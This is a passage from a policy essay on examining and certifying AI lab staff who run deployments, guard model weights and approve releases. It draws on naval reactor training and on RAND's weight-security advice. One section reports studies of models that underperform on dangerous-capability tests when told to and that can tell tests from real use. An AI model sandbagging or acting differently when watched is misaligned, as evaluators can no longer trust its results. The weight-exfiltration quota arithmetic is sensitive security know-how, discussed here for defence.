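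A good candidate would see that fewer blocks may mean the filter is missing requests it should stop. The lab chose the 10% at random, so the two groups should be sending similar requests, and the difference probably comes from the new version. The gap is too large to be chance, because the filter should have blocked about 800 requests from the 10% and has blocked 300. She would put the group back on the old version before looking for the cause, since a rollback takes minutes and does little harm if she is wrong. Then she would send a test request that the filter ought to block, to check that the rollback had worked. She would save the records from the past hour and wake the safety lead, because somebody has to find out what the filter let through.

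If the board asked why the filter was blocking less, she should say she doesn't know. She might suggest that the new version passes text in a form the filter can't read. Or, if the filter checks answers as well as questions, the new model may be refusing more requests itself. In that case the rollback was unnecessary, but it was still the right decision at 2.40.

The board could then tell her that the rollback tool displays a success message but the rate hasn't moved. She should stop trusting the message, check another way which version is serving requests, and withdraw the service from that group if she can't be sure within a few minutes.

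A candidate would fail by treating the drop in blocks as good news because every dashboard was green, and leaving a note for the day shift. A candidate who knew the rollback command by heart could still fail by considering the job finished when the success message appeared. The control panel light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way, because it showed that the signal to close a valve had been sent when the valve was still open. A candidate who shut down the whole service wouldn't necessarily fail, but the board should ask her why she cut off the 90% of users whose version was working.

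The examiners should write down examples of good and bad answers before they examine any candidates, for the same reasons that favour structured interviews. They should also retire each case after a few candidates have had it, because people will talk about it.

### The weight custodian

A custodian spends most of her time deciding who may access the weights and for how long, watching for unusual use, and revoking access. A lab can't test her honesty with an exam, so the qualification card has to supplement vetting and the two-person rule.

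The weights custodian first needs to know where every copy is and which people and programs can read it. RAND recommends that labs at its third security level and above keep weights in a few centrally managed places and let staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. RAND also notes that many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying their internals, give the user the full weights. A custodian who doesn't know this might approve a researcher's ordinary request and create a way around every other control.

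The qualification card should also cover configuration errors. RAND recommends special training on them for anyone who manages weight storage, even at its second security level. One example it cites, disclosed in 2023, is Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposing 38 terabytes of confidential data online. An examiner could ask a candidate to find five deliberate mistakes in a copy of the storage system.

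Under supervision, she would grant access with an end date, refuse a request and explain why, and trace who had used a particular copy over the past month. She would also help authorise a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND's version requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each copy.

RAND also lists warning signs of theft, including a jump in the amount of data leaving the system, large outputs that no human could read, unusually long connections and a sudden increase in the number of connections. An honest researcher who moves a saved model before a deadline will cause several of these at once, so the exam should mix real attacks from past cases with innocent activity, and count false accusations as well as misses. Candidates also need to take colleagues' worries seriously. RAND cited a US Defense Department finding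 that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

A board could ask a candidate whether a set of limits on data removal is safe. RAND suggested, as an example, letting each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte a month out of the secure environment, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one account would need about 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. A good candidate would ask what happens if the accounts work together or one attacker takes over all of them. Fifty accounts could remove the whole model in 20 months. RAND also advised assuming that the useful part of a model may be a tenth the size of the file, which would cut the time to two months.

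In one year the 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the model, although RAND suggested elsewhere that the total should stay below about 1%. The two figures come from separate examples, so RAND's reasoning isn't necessarily wrong, but a lab that copied the quota without the overall cap would have a serious gap, and a candidate who could only recite the quota would miss it.

The most important drill is cutting off access. In one scenario, the legal department calls the custodian on a Friday afternoon to say that an engineer is under investigation for theft and will find out within the hour. The custodian has to close his account, cancel the keys he made for automated programs, stop jobs he has already started, and look for copies on the research machines. Observers then try to get in with his old credentials, because disabling the account alone would look like success but leave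 the other routes open.

A second drill should put her under pressure from someone senior. RAND warned that an attacker might break an important service, hoping that staff would bypass security in the rush to repair it. An observer could play an executive who calls at midnight and demands an emergency copy of the weights. She passes if she refuses to act without the other approvers and tells him how to reach them.

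She would be authorized to remove anyone's access, including the chief executive's, and to grant access for a limited time. She could never grant herself access, and she could not copy the weights alone. Her qualification would lapse if she changed teams or failed the repeat vetting, which RAND recommends every six months for people with access to the weights. She would lose it immediately if she bypassed the two-person rule, even if she meant well.

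Custody of weights conflicts with naval practice in a way the other two roles don't. The Navy wants an officer to understand the whole plant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of AI techniques, made compartmentalisation their central principle, so that few people have complete knowledge. The same reasoning applies to weights, since someone who knows every storage path and every alarm is the person best able to steal them, or the most useful one for a thief to target. A lab could train all custodians in the principles and divide the details, with one group learning the storage system and another the alarms. Each group would be slower in an emergency involving both systems, so they would have to drill together.

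### The release approver

Release approvers, like the headquarters engineers at Naval Reactors, don't operate anything. Krahn wrote that a qualification based mainly on performance, like the crews', would therefore not suit the engineers. Instead, their seniors question them about their decisions and regard common sense as almost as important as technical background. The engineers earn signature authority in steps, which is the feature most worth copying. A lab could use four levels of signature authority.

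| Level | What the approver may sign | What she must have done first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small changes to a model already in use, such as reworded instructions | Passed a written exam on evaluation results and made 20 shadow decisions |
| 2 | A new version of an existing model, with the same users and tools | Defended her judgement of two past releases before a board, including one the lab regretted |
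| 3 | A model with new abilities, or new tools for an existing one | Served as second reader on five such releases and passed a rehearsed launch |
| 4 | Anything the lab can't take back, such as publishing weights | Held level 3, and won the agreement of someone outside the company's management |

In a shadow decision, the candidate reads the same evidence as the qualified approver and writes down her own verdict and reasons before she sees his. They then discuss the differences. This borrows from Google's reversed shifts and from Rickover's rule that his interviewers write separately. Her written reasons also give the lab a record of how she thinks, which a multiple-choice exam wouldn't.

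The written exam would deal mainly with the limits of test results. Suppose testers ask a model 300 dangerous questions and it never gives a harmful answer. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%. If users ask 10,000 such questions a day, that could mean up to 100 harmful answers a day. This calculation assumes that users ask in the same way as the testers, but attackers will try things the testers didn't think of. An approver should be able to do the calculation and explain the assumption. She should also check whether the testers used the version the lab is about to release, how long they had, and whether they ran the model with the same tools that customers will get.

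The approver also needs to know her own lab's rules, including what triggers an evaluation, to understand what she is signing. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that follow the EU's code must set out these triggers, and how they reduce risks, in a safety framework before releasing a model.

Before the test results arrive, the release approver should write down what would make her stop the release. For example, she might refuse if expert testers got useful help with a dangerous task in more than 1 of 50 attempts, or if they had less than a week with the final version. A bad result is much harder to explain away if she has already described it. The qualification board would typically give a candidate a summary of an upcoming release and ask for her stopping conditions. She should fail if she can't name a result that would stop the release, or if she would refuse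 whatever the results were, because in either case the tests wouldn't affect her decision.

Dissent needs a fixed procedure, since people tend to go quiet when a launch is close. Everyone the approver consults would write a recommendation before any meeting. The approver could overrule them but would have to answer each objection in writing, and the objector could add a reply. Three months after the launch, someone from another part of the company would compare the objections with what happened. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its testers had felt that something was off. A procedure like this would have made somebody explain why the test scores outweighed that feeling, though OpenAI might still have released the model.

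Approvers drill by rehearsing a launch. The candidate gets a long file of good results, but one line in it shows that half of the tests used an earlier version of the model. Colleagues play the head of sales, who has promised a customer access by Friday, and an engineer who thinks the difference between the versions is trivial. The board watches whether she finds the line, what she asks the engineer, and whether she gives in to the head of sales.

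A release approver at any level could refuse a release on her own. She would lose her authority for signing something she hadn't read, hiding an objection, or failing to disclose a financial interest in the launch. Her authority would be suspended if she moved to a job whose pay depends on sales. If she approved nothing for a year, she would drop back a level.

An approver shouldn't lose her qualification just because a release goes wrong. Otherwise she would learn to refuse everything, or to hide problems in releases she had already approved. A review should consider what she knew and what she could have found out when she signed.

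### Can a lab examine people on a system that changes every month?

The Navy has run the reactor type in its Ohio-class submarines since 1981. An officer could learn it in her twenties and find the plant mostly unchanged when she returned as captain. A lab may replace the model behind a service several times a year and adjust the instructions and filters in between. The rules also change. Anthropic has issued a new version of its safety framework about every four months.

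A lab that waited for an official exam on its current systems would never get one, because a published standard could hardly keep up with them. NIST added AI security to its catalogue in March 2024 with only a title, a code and a description, and published the knowledge and skills for it 21 months later. By April 2026 it had another edition ready, *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0*, which covered cryptography.

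The objection is much weaker than it looks, though, because the parts of these jobs age at different speeds.

| How long the knowledge lasts | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Comparing two groups of users fairly; proving that a rollback worked; recognising a fake emergency | The exam and the board |
| Months | Which filters run where; which tools the model can use | Short training and practice for each change |
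| Days | Which version is live; which faults the last shift found | A handover at the start of each shift |

Google wrote its learning checklists to be "relatively future-proof", leaving out detailed procedures and concentrating on whom to ask, what to read and what to understand. It also has newcomers rewrite the most outdated sections, and experts check the result. The newcomers learn the current system, and the team gets an up-to-date checklist.

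The company also teaches a class in which students pretend to take over a service they have never seen. They imagine that the whole Google News team has disappeared, and trace how a reader's request travels through the system. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to look for another way into the system, because their first map was too narrow. Afterwards, each student maps a service she will be on call for and presents it to a senior engineer, who often discovers that his own understanding of it is out of date.

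A good way for the board to examine a deployment operator would be to give her a copy of a service she doesn't know, some monitoring tools and two hours, and ask her to map the service and find the quickest safe way to shut it down. The exam would remain useful when the lab changes its systems, because it tests whether she can learn a new one.

The Search team runs an exercise that could help labs check people who have already qualified. Once a quarter, the team gradually damages a copy of its own system, and before each step everyone predicts what will happen and explains why. A lab could keep the predictions and see whose had become worse, which would show which operators need retraining more directly than a date on a qualification card. Failures that nobody predicted would show which parts of the system the whole team no longer understands.

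Each change still needs some training. Suppose a lab makes 20 small changes a month, such as a new threshold on a filter, and an operator needs five minutes to read about each one and answer a question on it. Once a month the lab adds something larger, such as a new tool, which takes two hours of training, including practice at switching it off. Once a year it rebuilds the service, and operators spend two days requalifying. The total is 60 hours a year, or about 3% of working time, and would be higher for someone who covered several services. No operator should take a shift before training on every change made since their last shift, and a big enough change should suspend everyone's qualification for the part that changed.

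The hard part is deciding what counts as a big change. A lab can replace a model without changing any filter or setting, and the new model may behave in ways the old one never did. Managers will also be tempted to call a change small, because a big one takes people off the rota. It would be safer if someone other than the person who wants the change classified it, and if any model with new abilities counted as a big change until the operators had worked with it.

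Learning principles doesn't prevent every error either. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned a sound principle about water levels and applied it where it didn't hold. AI staff will probably make the same kind of mistake, and they have less experience to help them correct it. Reactor crews train on faults that engineers have studied for decades, but before July 2026 nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate to break into another company. Drills for events like that are partly guesswork, and a lab would have to rewrite them after every surprise.

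### Questions without an agreed answer

An exam needs questions with known answers. These are easy enough to write for weight custodians and deployment operators, because an examiner can check whether a cancelled account still works or a filter is back on. Experts disagree about what the evaluations mean, so it is often impossible to write such questions for release approvers.

Tests of dangerous abilities are the clearest example. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models, when told to, could score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on other tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best models they tried could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A low score might therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring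 it out, or that the model held back, though neither study shows that a lab's model is hiding anything. Some experts would accept the score if the testers had also retrained the model to do its best. Others doubt that retraining reliably brings out an ability that a model is hiding.

An approver who understands both positions perfectly still has to sign or refuse. If the examiners all hold the same position, they will be inclined to pass candidates who agree with them, and senior engineers at Naval Reactors may have the same bias. The EU's code doesn't settle this. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, outside evaluators should be "appropriately qualified" under the code, but that applies to the people who run the tests, not to the approver who decides what to do with the results.

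A lab could at least find out which questions are fair by asking five experts with different views to decide each case separately before using it. If all five agree, the board can mark a candidate's decision right or wrong. If they split three to two, it can mark only her reasoning, by checking whether she noticed what the testers had left out, understood why the experts disagree, and could name evidence that would settle the question. The proportion of cases that split the experts would also show how much of the approver's job an exam can test, which might be very little for the most dangerous model abilities.

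For years, a release approver's record won't be much help in judging her competence. Suppose a lab plans 12 major releases a year and one in ten has a serious problem. That is about six bad releases in five years. A strong approver who catches 80% of bad releases would stop about five of the six. A weak one who catches 40% would stop two or three on average, but would have an 18% chance of stopping at least four and looking competent. In practice the lab would know even less, because it never finds out whether a release it refused would have gone wrong. Rickover likewise couldn't find out how the officers he turned down would have performed.

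Approvers could build a record faster by making small forecasts before each launch, such as how many users will complain in the first week that the model flatters them, or whether the team will have to undo the release within a month. The results would come in days or weeks, so a lab could soon see who was consistently overconfident. A good record on complaints would still be only weak evidence of how well the same person judges the risk of a rare catastrophe.

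## Could qualification keep up with the speed of lab hiring?

A lab could probably qualify its privileged staff as fast as it hires them if it kept them to a few hundred. If it had a thousand and grew as fast as Anthropic has been growing, it would run short of experienced people to coach newcomers. Money would be a much smaller problem.

### How fast the labs are growing

Anthropic has the best recent figures because it had to describe its workforce before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, or about 170% a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Recent growth was even faster according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on one of the company's own studies, which has the company tripling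 in size over the past year.

OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, a 78% increase in roughly nine months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026) took these figures from a March Financial Times story that relied on two unnamed people. Reuters could not confirm the story, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept to the plan.

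The other three labs belong to larger companies, so their staff are harder to count. Google DeepMind probably has several thousand. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI group in October 2025, leaving just under 3,000, but that figure is now a year old. SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, and its total of about 22,000 employees includes the people who build rockets and satellites.

Labs rarely publish how many people leave. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job histories, estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. If people leave at a steady rate, the companies lose about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of them a year, respectively. The estimates predate the summer of 2025, when Meta offered some of its rivals' researchers packages reportedly worth more than $100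 million. At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026.

Fast growth also means most people are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that half of Anthropic's staff had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The company hasn't confirmed this, but steady growth of 170% a year would put median tenure at a little over eight months even if nobody ever left. A naval officer nine months into her nuclear career would still be training at the prototype.

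No lab appears to publish how long it takes to prepare someone for a privileged role, or how many people have access to its weights. Meta has long put new engineers through Bootcamp, an introductory course that traditionally lasted about six weeks. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that his team launched the coding agent Codex seven weeks after starting to write it. If the team had begun a 12-week qualification on the same day, nobody would have passed until five weeks after the launch.

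### How the Navy grew around 1960

The Navy also had to qualify many more people quickly. In 1957 it had three nuclear submarines in operation and seven more ships under construction. Between 1959 and 1967 it commissioned 41 ballistic missile submarines, each with two full crews.

Rickover's original sources of officers could not supply that many. He had staffed the first submarine with experienced submariners, and most of his headquarters engineers came from a naval construction course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The number of volunteers from that course dropped sharply around 1960, Crawford recalled in his U.S. Naval Institute article, so the programme began recruiting people who had not yet served at sea. Krahn wrote that it opened direct entry to top graduates of the Naval Academy, then to students from the Navy's college training scheme, and finally to people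 from its Officer Candidate School. These recruits did so well that the programme eventually stopped taking officers from other naval duties. It adopted the motto "get 'em young and train 'em right".

Wider recruitment didn't create more training places, which Crawford said were always scarce, especially at the prototypes. The Navy built more prototypes but, according to Krahn, never shortened the year of training.

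The programme also found teachers outside the fleet. Staff from its two laboratories did most of the training for the crews of the first two submarines. Later, Rickover chose recent college graduates to teach general subjects such as mathematics at Nuclear Power School. An AI lab could similarly hire professional teachers for statistics, leaving its few experienced operators free to coach.

The Navy's task was easier in other ways. Submarines take years to build, so the Navy knew well in advance how many officers it would need. Those officers also owed it several years of service in return for their training. A lab may decide to launch a new service within months, and its staff can resign at any time. In California, where several labs have their headquarters, employers generally cannot legally stop departing staff from joining a competitor.

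Even so, the Navy now pays heavily to find and keep nuclear operators. In 2023 it offered recruits up to $75,000 to enlist in the nuclear field, and it pays some nuclear sailors up to $100,000 to re-enlist. Officers who agree to stay can earn tens of thousands of dollars more a year. The Navy as a whole fell about 7,500 short of its target for enlisted recruits in 2023, then met its targets for the next two years. The bonuses suggest that the Navy has persistent trouble keeping nuclear staff, but they are a poor measure of how many posts are empty.

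Anthropic's hiring is almost the opposite of the Navy's in the 1960s. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior people make up a shrinking share of its technical recruits. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the share fell from 27% to 9% as teams began to use Claude to write code and find bugs. Experienced recruits should qualify faster, but the lab will have fewer people who learned the work there from the beginning, and it may need such people as coaches in a few years.

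### The arithmetic

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff in privileged roles, wants 60% more within a year, and loses 15% of the original staff over that year. It has to qualify 750 people, 600 for new posts and 150 to replace those who leave. If each qualification takes 12 weeks, about 173 people are in training at any time (750 × 12 ÷ 52). With three trainees to a coach, the lab needs about 58 coaches. If a board of three examiners each spend four hours on every candidate, that adds 9,000 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs.

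Those inputs are all assumptions. The table repeats the calculation with more realistic rates: 78% planned growth and 18% turnover for OpenAI, and 170% growth and 11% turnover for Anthropic. The calculation still assumes that the number of privileged roles grows as fast as the company.

| Case | New qualifications a year | In training at any time | Coaches | Examiners' hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
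| 1,000 staff, 60% growth, 15% turnover | 750 | 173 | 58 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 staff, OpenAI's rates | 960 | 222 | 74 | 11,520 |
| 1,000 staff, Anthropic's rates | 1,810 | 418 | 139 | 21,720 |
| 340 staff, Anthropic's rates | 615 | 142 | 47 | 7,385 |

In the third case the lab would struggle to find enough coaches. If it also grew by 170% last year, only about 330 of its 1,000 privileged staff have been there for more than a year, and about two-fifths of those 330 would have to coach. If each trainee needs an hour of coaching a day, a coach with three trainees would spend nearly two-fifths of her week on them. The same experienced people would also have to sit on the boards and deal with the worst faults.

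The cost in pay looks modest by comparison. Anthropic spent about $322,000 per employee in its latest reported quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). At that rate, 12 weeks of a trainee's time costs about $300,000. Training 750 people a year would cost roughly $220 million even if they did no useful work during training. That is about 3% of what Anthropic now spends on staff.

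But 1,000 may be far too high an estimate of privileged staff. Anthropic has about 3,000 technical employees, and few of them need to copy weights or approve releases. RAND's suggested limits would give at most 170 people access to weights. If a lab ran ten services, each with two operators on duty around the clock, it would need about 120 operators, allowing for leave and training. Adding 50 release approvers brings the total to 340, the number in the last row of the table.

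That row probably still overstates the load, because access doesn't have to grow with the company. Sales, finance and recruitment have been growing faster than Anthropic's technical teams, and a lab with three times as many salespeople doesn't need three times as many weight custodians. If the lab kept the number of people with access at 340, it would have to replace only the 37 or so who left each year, plus anyone who moved to another job inside the company. Three coaches could train 37 replacements. So whether qualification can keep up depends much more on how tightly a lab limits access than on how fast it hires.

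The first year is different because nobody has qualified yet. Suppose the lab picks 20 of its best people as the first coaches, examines them with outside help, and gives each of them three trainees. After 12 weeks it has 60 more qualified people. If a third of every class then becomes coaches, the next two classes have room for 120 and 240 trainees, so the lab could qualify all 340 people in about nine months. But most of the last class's coaches would have qualified no more than 12 weeks before it began.

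### Ways to reduce the load

The next table applies four changes to the first case, with 750 new qualifications a year. The sizes of the changes are guesses.

| Change | In training at any time | Coaches | Examiners' hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 58 | 9,000 |
| Half as many privileged staff | 87 | 29 | 4,500 |
| Tiers: a fifth take the full course, and the rest take two weeks and a one-hour check by one examiner | 58 | 19 | 2,400 |
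| Credit: two-fifths of newcomers need only 4 weeks | 127 | 42 | 9,000 |
| Automated practice and tests: five trainees to a coach, boards half as long | 173 | 35 | 4,500 |
| Half as many staff, and tiers | 29 | 10 | 1,200 |

Cutting the number of people with access saves the most qualification work for the least effort, and it leaves fewer people who could steal the weights. It also slows research. Scientists who used to load a model's weights themselves would have to ask a custodian or use a restricted tool, and some research into how models work needs the full weights. If only a handful of people can do a job, each of them also becomes a more obvious target for bribery, and one illness can leave a gap in the rota.

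AI agents might let a smaller group do the same work. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But somebody has to check what the agents do. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and they called human attention the bottleneck. Suppose one qualified operator directs ten agents that all use her permissions. The lab avoids qualifying nine more people, but her qualification is only reassuring if she can follow what all ten agents are doing.

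Tiers reduce the load by nearly as much as the table shows only if the lower tier really is less dangerous. Someone who can reword a chatbot's instructions probably doesn't need a 12-week course. But someone who qualified to make small changes may be making large ones a year later because the team was short-staffed. An attacker could also combine several low-tier accounts to do something that no single one allows. The lab would have to check regularly what people in the lower tier can reach, which would use up some of the time saved.

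Supervised work doesn't shorten the qualification, so it isn't in the table, but it makes trainees useful sooner. Suppose trainees do half of a qualified person's work during their last six weeks. About 87 of the 173 would be at that stage, and together they would do the work of about 43 people. The Navy has always relied on this, since officers stand real watches under instruction. However, a busy team might treat the arrangement as permanent, with a supervisor who signs for work he hasn't seen. A lab could reduce that risk by ending supervised access automatically after, say, 16 weeks, so that a trainee who hasn't qualified by then has to stop doing the work.

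A lab could let experienced recruits take the exam as soon as they like and skip training in whatever they can already do, but still require everyone to face the board and pass the drills on the lab's own systems. This would be safer than giving credit for earlier jobs, even for an engineer who has spent five years on call at a large internet company. No published qualification exists for these roles, so the lab would have to guess what skills a job title at another company reflects. Experience elsewhere can also mislead, as good training on one plant misled the naval veterans at Three Mile Island. The Navy makes even its own people requalify when they join a ship.

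Automated tests would mostly save coaching time. A program could introduce a new fault into a copy of the service, record what the trainee does, and mark the result, so she could practise at any hour without a coach. Because the faults could differ every time, stolen answers would help much less than they did at Charleston. But a program would struggle to detect a correct guess, which a human examiner can discover by asking one more question. An unsupervised candidate could also have an AI model do the test for her. And if the lab used its own model to write and mark the exams, it would be relying on the model to assess the people responsible for restraining it.

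### Would candidates refuse?

Labs pay so much for good people that their recruiters are likely to worry about losing candidates over any extra requirement, such as an exam. OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

No lab seems to have measured how many candidates an exam would put off. If one in 20 declined, a lab that needed 750 people would have to find about 40 more, which would be inconvenient but manageable. It would matter far more if those who declined were the people the lab most wanted. A lab could find out by mentioning the qualification in a random half of its job advertisements and comparing who applied. Vetting, including any limits on foreign staff, would probably deter more people than the exam, because candidates can study for an exam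 but can't change their nationality or relatives.

People who already work at a lab have strong reasons to put up with the inconvenience. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese report that relays CNN, cites an estimate that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held stock worth more than $1 million at its IPO price. The estimate comes from Hill.com, a firm that tracks shares in private companies. Its founder said that very few people leave, because they know how much they would be giving up, but he gave no departure rate. This incentive to stay may weaken, since employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading and, as Kedrosky pointed out, newer recruits may have received their stock at much higher prices.

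It is less clear that a qualification would attract anyone. Krahn recommended prestige as a way to keep people who had already qualified, which doesn't show that exams attract recruits. The clearest attraction he described was free education. Rickover had arranged a graduate programme in nuclear engineering at MIT for his officers, and Krahn said it helped with recruitment. Engineers also competed to run one of the naval nuclear programme's field offices, a post with its own examinations, and Krahn noted that a senior management job usually followed. A lab could offer something similar by choosing the heads of its security and deployment teams from people who had qualified.

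The lab could also pay people for passing, as the Navy pays for scarce nuclear skills. A bonus of $50,000 a year for 1,000 people would cost $50 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's current spending on staff. But the bonus would give candidates another reason to cheat, and examiners who are their friends another reason to be lenient, so the lab would need to bring in outside examiners first.

A lab could avoid many refusals by requiring qualification only for privileged roles. A researcher who objects to the exam could still join and work through tools that don't expose the weights. It would be harder to handle a famous researcher who wants direct access on the first day and has an offer from a competitor. If the lab makes an exception for him, his colleagues will reasonably conclude that the exam is only for people with less bargaining power.

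## Should qualification be required, and who should decide who passes?

A lab that lets a famous researcher skip the exam usually does so because a competitor would hire him without one. If every lab had to examine people before giving them direct access to weights, he would face an exam wherever he went. This is one of the better arguments for a requirement set by a legislature, a regulator or the labs acting together, rather than by each lab alone.

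Nobody now imposes a qualification requirement on staff in privileged roles at AI labs. Since June 2026 the US government has taken a close interest in who works at the labs, but mostly in their nationality and foreign ties, and hardly at all in whether they can do the job.

### The case for a requirement

Few people seem to have argued publicly for examining lab staff, so the case for it has to rely on proposals about other people. An essay in TIME argued that users of powerful AI systems should qualify as members of the armed forces do. Service members pass courses, apprenticeships or oral exams before they may drive a ship or fire a weapon, and the standard is higher for more dangerous equipment and for roles with more freedom to make decisions. Units must qualify too, so an aircraft carrier and its air wing must show that they can work together even if every pilot has already passed.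 A lab that splits its knowledge of weight storage between two teams would need a similar joint test.

The essay's reasoning applies better to lab staff than to users. The developer's filters restrict people using a public model, but a deployment operator can switch those filters off. Each lab also has at most a few thousand people in privileged roles, so examining them would cost far less than examining the public.

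The worst errors by staff in privileged roles are rare and may be impossible to undo, so a lab has to judge people before they start rather than by their first few weeks' results. This justifies an exam only if the exam detects the weaknesses that lead to severe errors. Missing knowledge was the main cause of only two of the eight recent incidents and decisions described earlier. In several of the others, a system that blocks dangerous changes would have helped more than an exam.

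The competition argument depends on who bears the cost of training and the harm from incidents. Suppose a lab limits its privileged roles to 340 people and trains 37 replacements a year. At Anthropic's pay levels, 12 weeks of training for each would cost about $11 million a year. Suppose also that the lab has a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $10 billion of harm, and that qualification would prevent a fifth of such incidents. The expected saving of $20 million a year would exceed the cost. But if the lab would bear only 30% of the harm, its own saving would be $6 million, and it would lose money on the program. It would then need a law or an agreement with its rivals to make the sensible choice and require qualification.

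Some evidence suggests that labs think this way. Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. It also reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had made a similar move in April. So competition doesn't stop a lab from spending on safety, but it may delay the spending until something goes wrong.

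In War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, naval officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez argued that the Navy should put one officer in charge of its AI weapons, with control over training and over who could join the programme. They noted that Rickover had used his civilian powers to assign people to his programme, so the Navy could not easily overrule him. The equivalent at a lab would be someone who can reject a candidate without the support of the executive who wants the post filled.

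Naming a person does little good unless she can refuse and has time to check. Otherwise, naming her only settles who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

### The case against

The strongest objection is that nobody has shown that qualification works for AI. The government's biosecurity advisers rejected a national reliability programme partly for lack of evidence, and AI labs have even less evidence. The calculation above assumes that qualification prevents a fifth of incidents, but that figure is invented. If qualification prevented less than 11%, the requirement would cost more than it saved.

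This is a good reason not to write a detailed exam into law, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because labs already use two-person rules and background checks without published proof that they prevent weight theft. Exams can also do harm, as they did among missile officers at Malmstrom, so a rule is riskier if the lab can't change it quickly.

A requirement may also produce paperwork instead of skill. A lab that examines people only because it must wants everyone to pass, whereas one trying to learn who is ready expects some to fail. The first lab's records would still look normal. The Energy Department completed its qualification programme on paper years before anyone could be confident that its staff were able to challenge a contractor. The failure rate gives outsiders a rough idea of whether a lab's exams are a real test. About a tenth of naval students fail in their first year, so a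 lab that had never failed anyone would need to explain why.

The argument about lost talent applies to vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Rules that treat all foreigners as suspects would push some of these people towards other countries, and China is recruiting hard. An exam on rolling back a failed release would not have this effect, because foreign researchers can pass it as easily as Americans. A law that required both this kind of vetting and an exam could drive good people away from the labs and lead critics to blame the exam.

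Finally, an examiner would have power over careers, which is what naval officers resented about Rickover. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, raises the same problem about access to AI models: who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused. It was written about customers and governments, but a lab employee who fails a board could fairly ask the same questions.

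American law already offers some protection. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a power company could not require a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs, because the requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones and the company could not show that they had anything to do with the work. A lab's exam would therefore be legally safest if it closely resembled the job, which would also make it useful.

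A lab could limit the remaining damage by publishing the criteria, explaining decisions in writing and letting a candidate who fails appear before a second board with different members. A candidate who fails should lose the privileged role but keep her job. Rickover would have given up very little by adopting these protections.

### How Britain certifies its bankers

Britain has tried something close to this on a large scale. After the financial crisis and banks' admissions that they had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a commission under the MP Andrew Tyrie. It reported in 2013 that the regulator's advance approval of bankers had achieved little, and that the most senior bankers escaped blame because nobody could establish who had been responsible for what. Parliament replaced the system, and the new one applied to banks from March 2016 and later to insurers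 and tens of thousands of other financial firms.

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the regulators still approve the top managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. The firm decides about the next group, whose work could cause "significant harm" to the firm or its customers. It must certify that each of them is fit for the job before they start and again every year, taking account of honesty, competence and financial soundness. It must also get references going back six years, and previous employers have to disclose serious breaches of the conduct rules, which makes it harder for someone who has misbehaved at one bank to start afresh at another.

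At firms that trade by computer, the people who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm need a certificate, and their job is very similar to a release approver's. People who approve major changes to an algorithm, or monitor whether it still complies with the rules, also need one. This shows that a legislature and a regulator can define such a role without knowing what the next algorithm will look like.

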